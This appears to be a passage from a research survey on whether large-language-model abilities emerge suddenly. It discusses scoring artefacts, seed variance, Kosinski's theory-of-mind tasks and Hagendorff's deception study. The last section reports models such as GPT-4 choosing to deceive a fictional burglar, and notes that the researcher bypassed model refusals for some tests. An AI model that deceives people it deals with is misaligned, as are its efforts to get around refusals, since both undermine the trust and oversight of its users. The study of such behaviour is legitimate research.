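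The wrong options cause the problem, and they enter the calculation at the rescaling step. Suppose a model gives the correct one of four options a probability of 40%. It gets the item right if it spreads the other 60% evenly, with 20% on each wrong option, but gets it wrong if it puts 50% on one of them. As models grow, they tend to give more probability to both the right answer and the listed wrong answers, and the amount on the wrong ones can vary by orders of magnitude. These fluctuations don't cancel out over many items, because a shift between two wrong options matters only if one of them has enough probability to compete with the right one.

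The probability of the right answer can thus rise steadily while the score stays flat, jumps or falls for a while, as in Wei's examples. The result also weakens the 2023 paper's hope that a continuous metric such as the Brier score would make progress predictable. It does not show that abilities appear suddenly, since a score can be unpredictable without jumping. Psychological tests can have the same problem. The result on Kosinski's popcorn stories, for example, depends on how the probabilities of both candidate answers, "popcorn" and "chocolate", change.

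### Forecasts from models that score zero

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026) gave a partly positive answer to Wei's open question. Forecasters can't extrapolate from a small model that scores zero on a test, so the researchers made the test easier by degrees. They showed models part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words masked, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token.

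They tried this on GSM8K with Delphi, a matched model series whose largest member took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Without hints, accuracy stayed near zero until about 10^22 operations. When the models could see half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 operations upwards scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help had much the same effect as extra scale. That allowed the researchers to fit a single formula to both:

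accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)).

Here C is the logarithm of the training computation, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve, F is a floor, and the β values are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the ordinary test. Fitted only to models trained with up to 10^20 operations, with hints from a stronger model, the formula predicted the accuracy of a model with a thousand times more computation to within 3 percentage points of the true value, 25.9%. A standard formula fitted to the unaided scores of the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

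Because the formula includes a floor, it can describe a score that stays flat and then rises. A sharp rise can therefore be predictable, and a rise that was predicted would not meet the 2022 definition's requirement of unpredictability. The method has so far worked on mathematics problems and expert-level exam questions, and it requires either a worked solution or a better model.

Other attempts at forecasting have had mixed success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law if developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that only a minority of such laws extrapolate reliably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with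 scale, while others level off or get worse. It uses a trained neural network instead of a fixed formula to make forecasts. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula.

### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Most published curves use one training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and the random order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when only the seed changes.

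In one study, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that had learned to handle longer sums and those that had not. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. If 45% of runs succeed at one size and 55% at the next, the most common result changes from failure to success even though the chance of success has risen by only 10 percentage points. Someone who trains one model per size may therefore see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on which cluster each run happens to land in.

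The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. One bad digit can still determine this score, but they also found clusters with ordinary loss on other tasks. Success did appear abruptly as model size increased. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers, and at three layers a distinct group of successful runs appeared. Most runs began to succeed only in larger models, so a curve drawn from single runs would have overestimated the minimum size.

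Training hundreds of full-sized language models would cost too much, so the researchers partly reset two Qwen2.5 models with random values and resumed training 80 times for each mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it failed to produce valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. Much of this difference therefore reflects whether a run learned the answer format. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the format also drives the better-known jumps on MMLU. If so, the threshold that Du and colleagues found there may partly mark the point at which a model learns how to answer an exam question.

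Their grammar experiment is closer to psychology. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct one based on sentence structure and a simpler one based on word order. They were then tested on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Models with three layers scored around 70%. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the word-order rule. Testing only one six-layer model could therefore have led to either conclusion about which rule models of that size learn.

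Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly. They used Pythia, an openly available model series with many saved copies from training, and studied ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then shot up between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, but earlier on average in larger models, and some of the smallest models never learned the task.

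The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the model saved just before it, which immediately produced most of the improvement. This is better evidence than the curve alone, because a probability that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand also looks flat on an ordinary graph. In an artificial task with a known solution, the loss itself had long plateaus and sharp drops. However, the models were small, and the tasks were far simpler than understanding a story about what a character believes.

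### Why small models fail to learn rare tasks

Larger models may learn more because frequent tasks interfere less with rare ones. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simplified model in which a network has room for a limited number of features. The network keeps the features with the highest value, which is the frequency of a feature's task multiplied by the amount of error the feature removes.

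Suppose that 95% of the training data belongs to a common task and 5% to a rare one, and that the successive features of each task reduce error on that task by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25 units. Weighted by share of the data, the common task's features reduce total error by about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature reduces it by 0.05. A network with room for four features will learn nothing about the rare task, however long it trains, but one with room for five will learn that task's first feature. Total error falls a little with each added feature.

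To test the idea in language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two invented tasks at controlled rates. One task was comparing arbitrary symbols by a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they also succeeded on new examples. A model learned less from a hundred examples given together every hundred batches of text than from one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

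Small models seem to forget between examples. In a model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often disturbed the parameters that the comparison task relied on. In a model with a billion parameters, updates from ordinary text and updates from the task were almost independent, so the model could build on what it had retained from previous examples. Huang and colleagues do not claim that this fully explains scaling, and they did not test larger models or more extreme frequencies.

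*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a related experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the training data, a model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds remained when the researchers measured loss. In both studies, the size a model needs depends on how often the task appears in the training data, so a threshold found with one body of text may not hold for another.

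### The in-context learning explanation

Lu and colleagues (2024) attribute many emergent abilities to in-context learning, a model's capacity to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, they tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One of these tested recall of facts about Hinduism and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words, so neither required much reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that further training on instructions improves performance without adding real reasoning ability.

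If Lu and colleagues are right, many apparent leaps are one ability, in-context learning, showing up in many tests. That would leave less to explain, but in-context learning itself would still need an explanation. Baherwani and colleagues cite evidence that it too develops within a short window of training. The survey also questions how far the conclusion applies to newer models, which do far better on mathematics and science than those Lu and colleagues tested.

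### Sharp curves and gradual mechanisms

Researchers still disagree about how common real leaps are. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* supports the view that some remain when the metric is changed, and criticises the 2023 paper's search of BIG-Bench for using too strict a threshold. That search counted a task as emergent only if its total rise reached about 100 times the typical step between models. The survey's example, a task with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, reaches only 8.5 times. The survey suggests that values from 20 upwards might also count, which would still exclude its own example.

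The same survey reports a study by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard, which found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is evidence against a universal model size at which abilities suddenly appear. It is weaker evidence about individual model families, because pooling models that improve suddenly at different sizes would also produce a gradual curve.

*From Approximation to Emergence* lists three possible causes of an observed jump: a threshold in the metric, the way models of limited size behave near a critical point, and the formation of a new mechanism. Even when the metric is continuous, the curve alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Windows on Theory gives the example of a network learning parity, which means determining whether certain digits in a string of zeros and ones contain an odd or even number of ones. Both error and loss drop abruptly,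 but the weights on the relevant digits grow more gradually. Conversely, if a model acquires many skills abruptly but at different times, its average loss can fall smoothly.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a model's behaviour and its internals need not change at the same time or equally abruptly. Whether a metric shows a smooth curve or a sudden jump, it therefore does not show how abruptly the underlying mechanism changed.

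## Did theory of mind appear suddenly, or did the scoring make it look so?

Of the three psychological studies, Kosinski's comes closest to the conditions that Schaeffer and colleagues described. Kosinski gave 11 language models 40 tasks and counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 of its prompts correctly. Most of the models solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved three-quarters. In an earlier version of the study, with shorter tasks and no controls, the largest rise came at a different point in the same series of models.

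### One story, sixteen prompts

The study uses false-belief tasks, in which a character believes something untrue and the respondent has to predict what the character thinks or does. Psychologists have given such tasks to young children since the 1980s. In the 20 "unexpected contents" tasks, a container's label does not match its contents. In the 20 "unexpected transfer" tasks, someone moves an object while the character is out of the room. The classic stories might have appeared in the models' training text, so research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote new ones.

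In the false-belief version of a story from Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023), Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn but can't see inside. The story uses the words "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so a model can't succeed by picking the more frequent one. In one prompt, Sam opens the bag and looks inside, and the model must say what it is full of, which is "popcorn". Another prompt ends with "She believes that the bag is full of", and the correct word is "chocolate".

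In the journal version, each task has eight scenarios. One is a story like this, and three are true-belief controls, nearly identical stories in which the character's belief is correct. In one control, described earlier, Sam looks inside the bag first and should believe that it holds popcorn. The other four scenarios repeat the first four with the two words swapped. Each scenario has two prompts, one about the real state of affairs and one about the character's belief, which makes 16 prompts per task and 640 in all.

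A model therefore has to cross a threshold on each prompt and then satisfy the all-or-nothing rule for the whole set of 16. In the preprint, text-davinci-003 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% after the direct prompt about Sam's belief and 82% after an indirect one about what she loves eating, and both answers received the same credit.

Seven of the 11 models, including GPT-1, GPT-2 and the smaller GPT-3 models, solved none of the 40 tasks. One version of the largest GPT-3 model, davinci-002, solved 5% (two tasks), and its successor, davinci-003, solved 20%. GPT-3.5-turbo also solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%. Small differences at the bottom of this range mean little, because a model that would solve 5% of such tasks in the long run scores zero on a set of 40 about 13% of the time.

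### The same models under a looser rule

Kosinski posted seven versions of the preprint between February 2023 and November 2024. In the early ones, each task consisted of a false-belief story and its reversed version, with three prompts for each. The scoring was also all-or-nothing, since a model had to answer all six prompts correctly, but it covered fewer prompts and included no true-belief controls. The March 2023 version was the first to include GPT-4.

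| Model | March 2023 preprint (6 prompts per task) | Journal version (16 prompts per task) |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-001 | about 40% | 0% |
| davinci-002 | 70% | 5% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 95% | 75% |

In the March preprint, the first gain is the largest. The smaller models solved almost no tasks, davinci-001 solved about 40%, and the later gains were 30, 20 and 5 percentage points. In the journal version, davinci-001 scores zero, like the smaller models, and the later gains grow from 5 to 15 to 55 points. A reader of the preprint could therefore have dated the arrival of theory of mind to the first GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, while a reader of the journal article would more naturally date it to GPT-4, three years later.

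The preprint's abstract and data suggested different dates for when the ability appeared. In the February 2023 abstract, Kosinski wrote that models published before 2022 "show virtually no ability" to solve the tasks, but in the body of the paper, davinci-001, which he dates to 2020, solved about 30% of them. In the March abstract, he moved the cut-off to models published before 2020. By then davinci-001's score had also risen to about 40%, a difference of about four of the 40 tasks, and davinci-003's had fallen from 93% to 90%, although the scoring rule was the same.

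### Why the two versions are not a clean comparison

Unlike rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic, comparing the two versions of the theory-of-mind study does not isolate the effect of scoring, because the questions and the scoring rule both changed. Kosinski corrected the original stories on the advice of the journal's reviewers, then added the true-belief controls. The final version also used GPT-4 from June 2023, three months newer than the GPT-4 in the preprint.

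In the published figures, davinci-003 solved 90% of the original tasks. Its score fell to 60% on the corrected stories without controls, and to 20% when the controls were included.

The score fell from 90% to 60% even though the number of prompts per task had dropped from six to four, which should have raised it. The corrected stories or their prompts must therefore have been harder for the model, perhaps because the originals contained accidental hints.

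The fall from 60% to 20% is harder to interpret. Kosinski attributes it to the controls, which would catch a model that had been relying on a shortcut. But the controls also lengthened each task from four prompts to 16. Suppose that all four sets of four prompts are equally hard, and that success on one set is independent of the others. A model that passes one set 60% of the time will then pass all four 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time. The model scored 20%, so the extra length would be enough to explain the whole drop. The model may still have used a shortcut on some tasks, but the drop alone is poor evidence that it did.

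If the stories had stayed equally hard and only the number of prompts had gone from six to 16, each March score in the series would be raised to the power 16/6. The four models would then score about 9%, 39%, 76% and 87%. GPT-4's actual score of 75% is not far below the expected 87%, but davinci-002 scored 5% rather than 39%, and davinci-003 scored 20% rather than 76%. Correcting the stories therefore did much to move the largest step to the end of the series, and the stricter scoring rule does not fully explain the change.

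### How much can a model get right and still score zero?

The formula p^L from the metric argument gives a rough estimate of accuracy per prompt, which the final scores don't show. If a model has the same chance p of answering each prompt correctly, and its errors are independent, it solves a share p¹⁶ of the 16-prompt tasks. Under these assumptions, davinci-002's score of 5% corresponds to 83% of prompts answered correctly, davinci-003's 20% to 90%, and GPT-4's 75% to 98%. These per-prompt figures are calculated here, not taken from Kosinski. Accuracy per prompt would have risen by 7 or 8 points from each model to the next, while the share of tasks solved rose by 15 and then 55 points.

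A score of zero is even less informative about accuracy. A model that answers 80% of prompts correctly would solve about 3% of tasks on average, and would fail all 40 tasks about a third of the time. A model that answers 70% of prompts correctly would fail all 40 nearly nine times out of ten.

Progress looks more even when measured by accuracy per prompt than by error rate. By the same calculation, the error rate falls from 17% to 10% and then to 2%. The first step cuts errors by a little less than half, and the second cuts them by about four-fifths. A reader who cares about how often a model goes wrong could therefore still fairly call GPT-4 the largest advance of the series. But the calculation does remove the impression that the older models could do nothing.

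It also depends on the prompts being independent, which is doubtful. The prompts in one task share characters, objects and wording, so a model that misunderstands the story may fail many of them together. Without that assumption, the totals allow a wide range of accuracy per prompt. A model that solves no tasks could be answering anywhere from none of the prompts correctly to 15 of every 16, or 94%. The range is 20% to 95% for davinci-003 and 75% to just over 98% for GPT-4. The published totals are therefore compatible with either a steep rise in accuracy per prompt or almost none.

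A plain average over prompts would also be misleading, because a model could score at the upper end of that range with no grasp of belief. A model that always names the true contents of the bag, whatever the question, would get all eight prompts about reality right. It would also get the belief prompts right in the six true-belief scenarios, because there the character believes what is true. It would fail only the two false-belief prompts, which are the ones the study was designed around. Its total would be 14 of 16, or 87.5%, which is more than the 83% estimated above for davinci-002.

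### The case for demanding every answer

Kosinski defends the strict rule as a guard against this kind of shortcut. His example is a model that assumes the character is always wrong. Under the rules of the early preprint, such a model would get full marks, since every story contained a false belief. Under the final rules, it would answer 10 of the 16 prompts correctly but still fail every task, because it attributes false beliefs to characters who have looked in the bag.

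*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 could pass a false-belief story about a bag but fail a version in which the bag was transparent. Kosinski objects that Ullman chose two of the 40 tasks and wrote eight variations that the model failed, which doesn't show how often it fails in general. Adding 120 controls addressed the same criticism more systematically.

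The strict rule also makes lucky passes very unlikely. A model that chose at random between the two candidate words would pass a six-prompt task once in 64 attempts, and a 16-prompt task once in about 65,000. Luck can't explain the 30 tasks GPT-4 solved, and neither of the simple shortcuts would have solved any of them.

The preprint also included checks that went beyond scoring answers as right or wrong. Kosinski shuffled the words of the popcorn story 10,000 times, which preserved the word frequencies but destroyed the plot. On these texts, davinci-003 gave the correct pattern of three answers only 3% of the time. He also tracked the model's probabilities sentence by sentence through a story about John, who puts a cat in a basket. When another character moved the cat to a box while John watched, the probability that John would look in the basket fell to 10%. A rule such as "people look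 where they last put things" would not predict this drop. John then put the cat back and left. When the other character moved it again, the model's predictions still had John looking in the basket. This evidence covers only two stories, but it comes from a model that scores 20% under the final rule.

A high score under the strict rule is therefore good evidence that a model can do what the tasks require, but a low score is weak evidence that it can't. Kosinski compares davinci-003's failures on stories with transparent containers to those of disadvantaged children on an intelligence-test item that required them to know what a regatta is. The model may have lacked the concept of transparency rather than the concept of belief. He adds that no experiment can prove the absence of theory of mind. A claim of sudden emergence requires showing that earlier models lacked the ability, so the study's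 zero scores are not enough to support it.

Examining individual answers would reveal much more than the totals do. Errors concentrated on the belief prompts of the controls would suggest that the model treats characters as mistaken by default. If errors fell mostly on the false-belief prompts, the model would be reporting what is true instead of what the character believes. Errors scattered across all 16 prompts would suggest something closer to unreliability. Kosinski put the tasks, the code and the models' responses online, so anyone could make this comparison, but nobody appears to have published results scored prompt by prompt. A graded measure would go further. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), for instance, starts from the ratio of the probabilities a model gives to an object's two possible locations.

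### Comparing the scores with children's

Kosinski matches GPT-4's 75% to the performance of six-year-olds. The children's figures are average results on ordinary false-belief tasks, taken from a meta-analysis of 178 studies. Unlike GPT-4, the children did not have to answer 16 prompts correctly to earn a point. Kosinski noted in the preprint that the format was in some ways harder for the models, which had no pictures or puppets and had to solve several variants of each story.

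Adults do not answer such questions perfectly either. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a human baseline of 83% correct on false-belief questions in a different set of stories. A person who answered 16 independent prompts at that rate would have a 5% chance of getting all of them right, which matches davinci-002's score. Real people would probably do better, since some of those errors come from a few inattentive participants and the control questions are easier. Still, a 5% score would not show that these adults had no theory of mind.

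The ages assigned to the models also depended on which study of children the preprint used for comparison. In February 2023, it gave 43% as the level of five-year-olds. A month later, with a different source for the children's results, it gave 43% as the level of children aged three and a half. Davinci-003 went from the level of nine-year-olds to that of seven-year-olds, although its score had dropped by only three points.

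### "Gradual" progress and a letter about a jump

Kosinski calls the progress gradual and connects it with the models' growing command of language. The paper's title no longer includes "spontaneously emerged", but the abstract of the last preprint version, posted in the week of publication, still does. In an interview with Dolan (2025), *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, Kosinski said the speed of progress had surprised him most, but progress can be fast without being sudden in the sense of the 2022 definition.

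He supports the link to language with a correlation of 0.98 between the models' scores on the two types of task, and suggests that a single factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives both. The scoring weakens this inference too, because most of the 11 models score zero on both types and GPT-4 scores far above the rest on both. Scores spread this way would correlate very highly almost regardless of what the tasks have in common.

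In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that "the sudden jump in performance in newer models" makes it likely that developers explicitly trained or engineered the models to solve theory-of-mind tasks. They start from Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal research against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one will do, though they grant that the rule may lack justification. They think learned associations could be enough to explain the models' performance, because the training text and the human feedback both come from people who have a theory of mind.

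The argument from suddenness is the weakest part of the letter. The jump is large under one scoring rule and small under another, so it is weak evidence of what developers did. Even a real jump would not point to deliberate training, which could just as easily produce steady gains from one version to the next. The suspicion of deliberate training is still reasonable, because OpenAI has not disclosed in detail what GPT-4 was trained on, and false-belief stories became a well-known test of language models during 2023.

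Pang and colleagues also propose a way to detect explicit training on false-belief stories. A model trained on them should see false beliefs where there are none, for example when the container is transparent. GPT-3.5, which came before the supposed jump, is the model known to make that mistake. GPT-4, which came after the jump, passed all the true-belief controls, which catch the same error, in 30 of the 40 tasks. By this criterion, the evidence for explicit training is weaker for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. Another proposal is to use tasks whose whole structure differs from anything in the published literature. These would be a harder test than Kosinski's stories, which keep the classic plots and change only the details. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

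The letter ends by arguing that success on isolated tasks is too little evidence for theory of mind and that researchers should build a cumulative case. Kosinski had anticipated part of this problem, which arises whether scores rise suddenly or gradually. In March 2023 he wrote that if models solve the tasks by exploiting some unknown regularity in language, children might be doing so too, and psychologists would have to re-examine decades of research. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) calls this conclusion controversial.

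### What newer models do on such tasks

No published study appears to have run the 2025 and 2026 models through the full set of 640 prompts, but the best of them do very well on related tasks. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. At every level of reasoning effort, GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container that fitted the character's belief and 0% to the one that held the object. When people take this test, their own knowledge influences their estimates. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved quite differently from GPT-5, and GPT-4o's answers fell into two clusters. Because the answers are probabilities, a pass mark did not create the contrast between GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the experiment does not show whether the change between versions was abrupt.

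*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) used a more demanding test, in which models had to plan and act so that someone else would end up with a particular belief, instead of just reading about beliefs. When that belief was false, GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of trials and people in about 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 48%, close to the human level, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in none. These scores again count only complete success, so Claude 3.5 Haiku may have made partly correct plans that earned no credit, just as models that scored zero in Kosinski's study may have given some correct answers.

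De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, examined what might explain such gains. They tested reasoning models, which are trained to write out a chain of thought before answering, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. The tests ranged from simple false-belief stories to stories involving sarcasm and double bluff. They also included a new story for each of Ullman's principles for the alterations that GPT-3.5 had failed, since the newer models might have seen his originals in training. The researchers ran Claude with its reasoning switched on and off, which comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than comparing different companies' models.

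The reasoning models did better when the wording or the story was changed. De Haan and colleagues think this is because these models find the correct solution more reliably, and doubt that the models have a fundamentally new way of thinking about minds. They cite earlier work on mathematics and programming, which concluded that this kind of training mostly helps a model reach answers its base model could already produce some of the time. Their comparison is imperfect, because companies restrict which settings outsiders can control, and it does not include the models from Kosinski's series.

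If a similar gain in reliability separated davinci-003 from GPT-4, a test that requires 16 correct answers in a row would have magnified it.

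## Did the ability to deceive appear suddenly?

Hagendorff's study of deception scores each choice separately, unlike the rule that reduced most of Kosinski's models to a score of zero. Each story ends in a single choice between two options. GPT-4 and ChatGPT nearly always picked the deceptive option in the simpler stories, while some older models did little better than chance. The scoring can still exaggerate such a gap, because a small shift in a model's preference can flip its choice, and the stories were so similar that the same shift could flip many choices at once.

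### Misleading a burglar

In the "false recommendation" task, the model has to imagine that it is in a house with a burglar. One room holds a cheap object and another holds a very expensive one, and only the model knows which is where. The burglar wants to steal the expensive object, and the story includes the line "You want to avoid this." When the burglar asks where the object is, the model must choose which room to point out. In the "false label" task, the model must choose which of two boxes to label with the expensive object's name before the burglar arrives. In both tasks, the deceptive choice is the room or box with the cheap object.

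These are the first-order versions. In the second-order versions, a friend has warned the model that the burglar expects a trick, so the model has to tell the truth for him to disbelieve it and go to the wrong place. Every deception task also has a false-belief counterpart without a burglar. In these, the model has already pointed or stuck on the label and has to predict where the other person will look.

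Hagendorff wrote the eight templates by hand and had GPT-4 produce 120 variants of each, with new names, objects and rooms but the same structure. He presented every variant with the options in both orders, which made 240 items per task, and set the temperature at or very near 0. GPT-4 sorted the answers into deceptive, non-deceptive and atypical, and assistants who did not know the hypothesis checked its classifications. Most of the ten models were from the GPT family, and the others were BLOOM and FLAN-T5. Hagendorff had to bypass refusals in some tests.

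On first-order deception, GPT-2 XL averaged about 50% and davinci-003 63%. The results for the two strongest models were:

| Task (recommendation / label) | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order: predict where the person looks | 99% / 83% | 99% / 98% |
| First-order: mislead the burglar | 90% / 98% | 98% / 100% |
| Second-order: predict where the person looks | 86% / 94% | 95% / 99% |
| Second-order: mislead the burglar | 6% / 3% | 12% / 62% |
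| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 3% / 4% | 70% / 73% |

For the last row, Hagendorff asked the models to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge. This raised GPT-4's score on the recommendation task by 58 percentage points but did not improve ChatGPT's. In the PNAS abstract, Hagendorff reports only the improved second-order figure for GPT-4, an average of 71.46%, and states that it depends on this kind of reasoning. The average without such reasoning is 37%.

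GPT-4 gained 58 points from an extra sentence in the prompt, without any change in its size or training. If developers later train a model to reason this way by default, as they do with reasoning models, it could score much higher than its predecessor, even though the predecessor needed only the extra sentence to do similarly well.

### Where is the jump?

GPT-2 XL averaged 50% on the two first-order tasks, davinci-003 63%, ChatGPT 94% and GPT-4 99%. The largest increase was the 31 points between davinci-003 and ChatGPT, but Hagendorff acknowledges that he cannot identify a clear threshold.

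Across the ten models, scores on first-order false beliefs correlate with scores on first-order deception at 0.61 for the recommendation task and 0.67 for the label task. He warns that with so few models these values "must be treated with caution". With ten data points, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so 0.61 falls short and 0.67 barely passes. A separate problem is that the ten models come from several families.

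Hagendorff is less careful about the older models, describing davinci-003 and GPT-2 XL as performing at chance level, "proving their inability to understand deception". The chance-level description is fair for GPT-2 XL, but davinci-003 made 301 deceptive choices out of 480, when guessing would produce about 240. If the 480 items were independent, a guesser would do that well less than once in ten million attempts. They are not independent, so the real odds are much less extreme, but a score of 63% does not prove inability. The abstract's claim that deception strategies were "nonexistent" in earlier models therefore goes further than the data.

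*Understanding Large Language Models* describes the same results as a leap. The review lists larger models, memorisation from larger datasets and newer training methods such as human feedback as possible causes. All three would explain a real leap, but part of the apparent leap may come from the test.

### How a two-option test can create a jump

Marking a two-option item right or wrong is the multiple-choice grading described earlier, so a steady change in probabilities can look like a sudden change in answers. Two features of the burglar test could make this worse. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate them and are not estimates for any of the ten models.

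The first concerns the order of the options. Language models often favor an option because of its position in the question. Suppose that the content of a story pushes a model towards the right answer with strength s, and that the model also has a bias b towards whichever option comes first. Both are in log odds, meaning the logarithm of one option's probability divided by the other's. The model's margin in favor of the right answer is then

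s + b if the right option comes first,

s − b if it comes second.

At temperature 0, the model picks the right option whenever this margin is above zero. As long as s is smaller than b in size, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% over both. Once s exceeds b, it scores 100%. If s falls below −b, it scores 0%. With a bias of b = 2, a series of steadily improving models would look like this:

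| Push from the content (s) | Probability of the right answer, listed first | Probability of the right answer, listed second | Average probability | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93% | 20% | 56% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 31% | 64% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 98% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| 2.4 | 99% | 60% | 79% | 100% |

The average probability rises by 7 or 8 points at each step, while the score stays at 50% for three models and then doubles. A model can therefore score 50% if its answers don't depend on the story at all or if it is close to solving the task. Hagendorff allows for a similar possibility when he writes that older models seem either to use "simple response heuristics" or to perform at chance on the false-belief tasks.

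Presenting both orders was still right, since it stops a model from earning a high score through position alone. Averaging the marks doesn't remove the bias, but averaging the margins would, because the mean of (s + b) and (s − b) is s. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) use this type of correction in a test with yes-or-no answers. They ask each question in a direct form and a logically reversed one, so a preference for "yes" raises one ratio of success rates and lowers the other by the same factor. Taking the geometric mean of the two ratios cancels the preference.

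If every variant had the same s and b, the only possible scores would be 0%, 50% and 100%. Any other score requires some variation in s or b. Davinci-003's 63%, for example, is what a model would score if it solved a quarter of the stories in both orders and chose by position in the rest. The combined percentage can't show whether that happened, but a count of how often each model changed its answer when the order changed would.

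The second calculation concerns how similar the items are. Suppose that a model's margins on the variants of one template follow a bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation d. At temperature 0, its accuracy is the share of the curve above zero,

accuracy = Φ(m/d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the mean margin rise from −1 to +1 as models improve. If the variants differ a lot, with a spread of d = 2, accuracy goes from 31% to 69%. If they differ little, with a spread of 0.5, the same improvement takes accuracy from 2% to 98%.

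A false jump in a test's total requires items to cross the threshold together, and copies of one template are likely to do so. Hagendorff told GPT-4 to add details to the stories without changing their structure, so a model that misjudges one variant may well misjudge most of the others. In the extreme case, 240 near-copies provide only as much information as a single question. His significance tests, most of which give p-values below 0.001, treat the items as independent evidence and therefore overstate the strength of the study's evidence about deception beyond these templates.

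The wording of the template also has a large effect. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 12% on second-order recommendations and 62% on second-order labels, although both tasks require the same double bluff. A researcher who used only one of these templates would have reached a very different conclusion about GPT-4 depending on which one they chose.

### What the test design cannot explain

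Position bias alone would give a model 50%, so it can't explain ChatGPT's scores of 6% and 3% on the second-order tasks. To score that low, ChatGPT must have almost always chosen the wrong option, whichever order the options were in. The story itself must have led it to the wrong answer. ChatGPT sent the burglar to the cheap object as if nobody had warned him, and Hagendorff also concludes that it mistook these tasks for their first-order versions.

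ChatGPT could usually follow the warning, but it failed to take it into account when it had to choose an action. On the matching prediction tasks, it correctly said where a forewarned person would look 86% and 94% of the time. GPT-4 also sometimes lost track of the objects. In one story, an ancient artifact was in a chest and a rubber duck was in a cardboard box. GPT-4 put the misleading label on the cardboard box and reasoned that the suspicious burglar would steal the chest instead, "which actually contains the artifact". It then concluded that the burglar would end up with the duck.

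The near-perfect first-order scores show competence on these items. Guessing and position bias can't explain them, because a model has to answer correctly with the options in both orders to score close to 100%. But a simple rule could explain them, such as "always name the place with the cheap object". A model following that rule would get every first-order task right and every second-order task wrong, and ChatGPT's results come close to that pattern.

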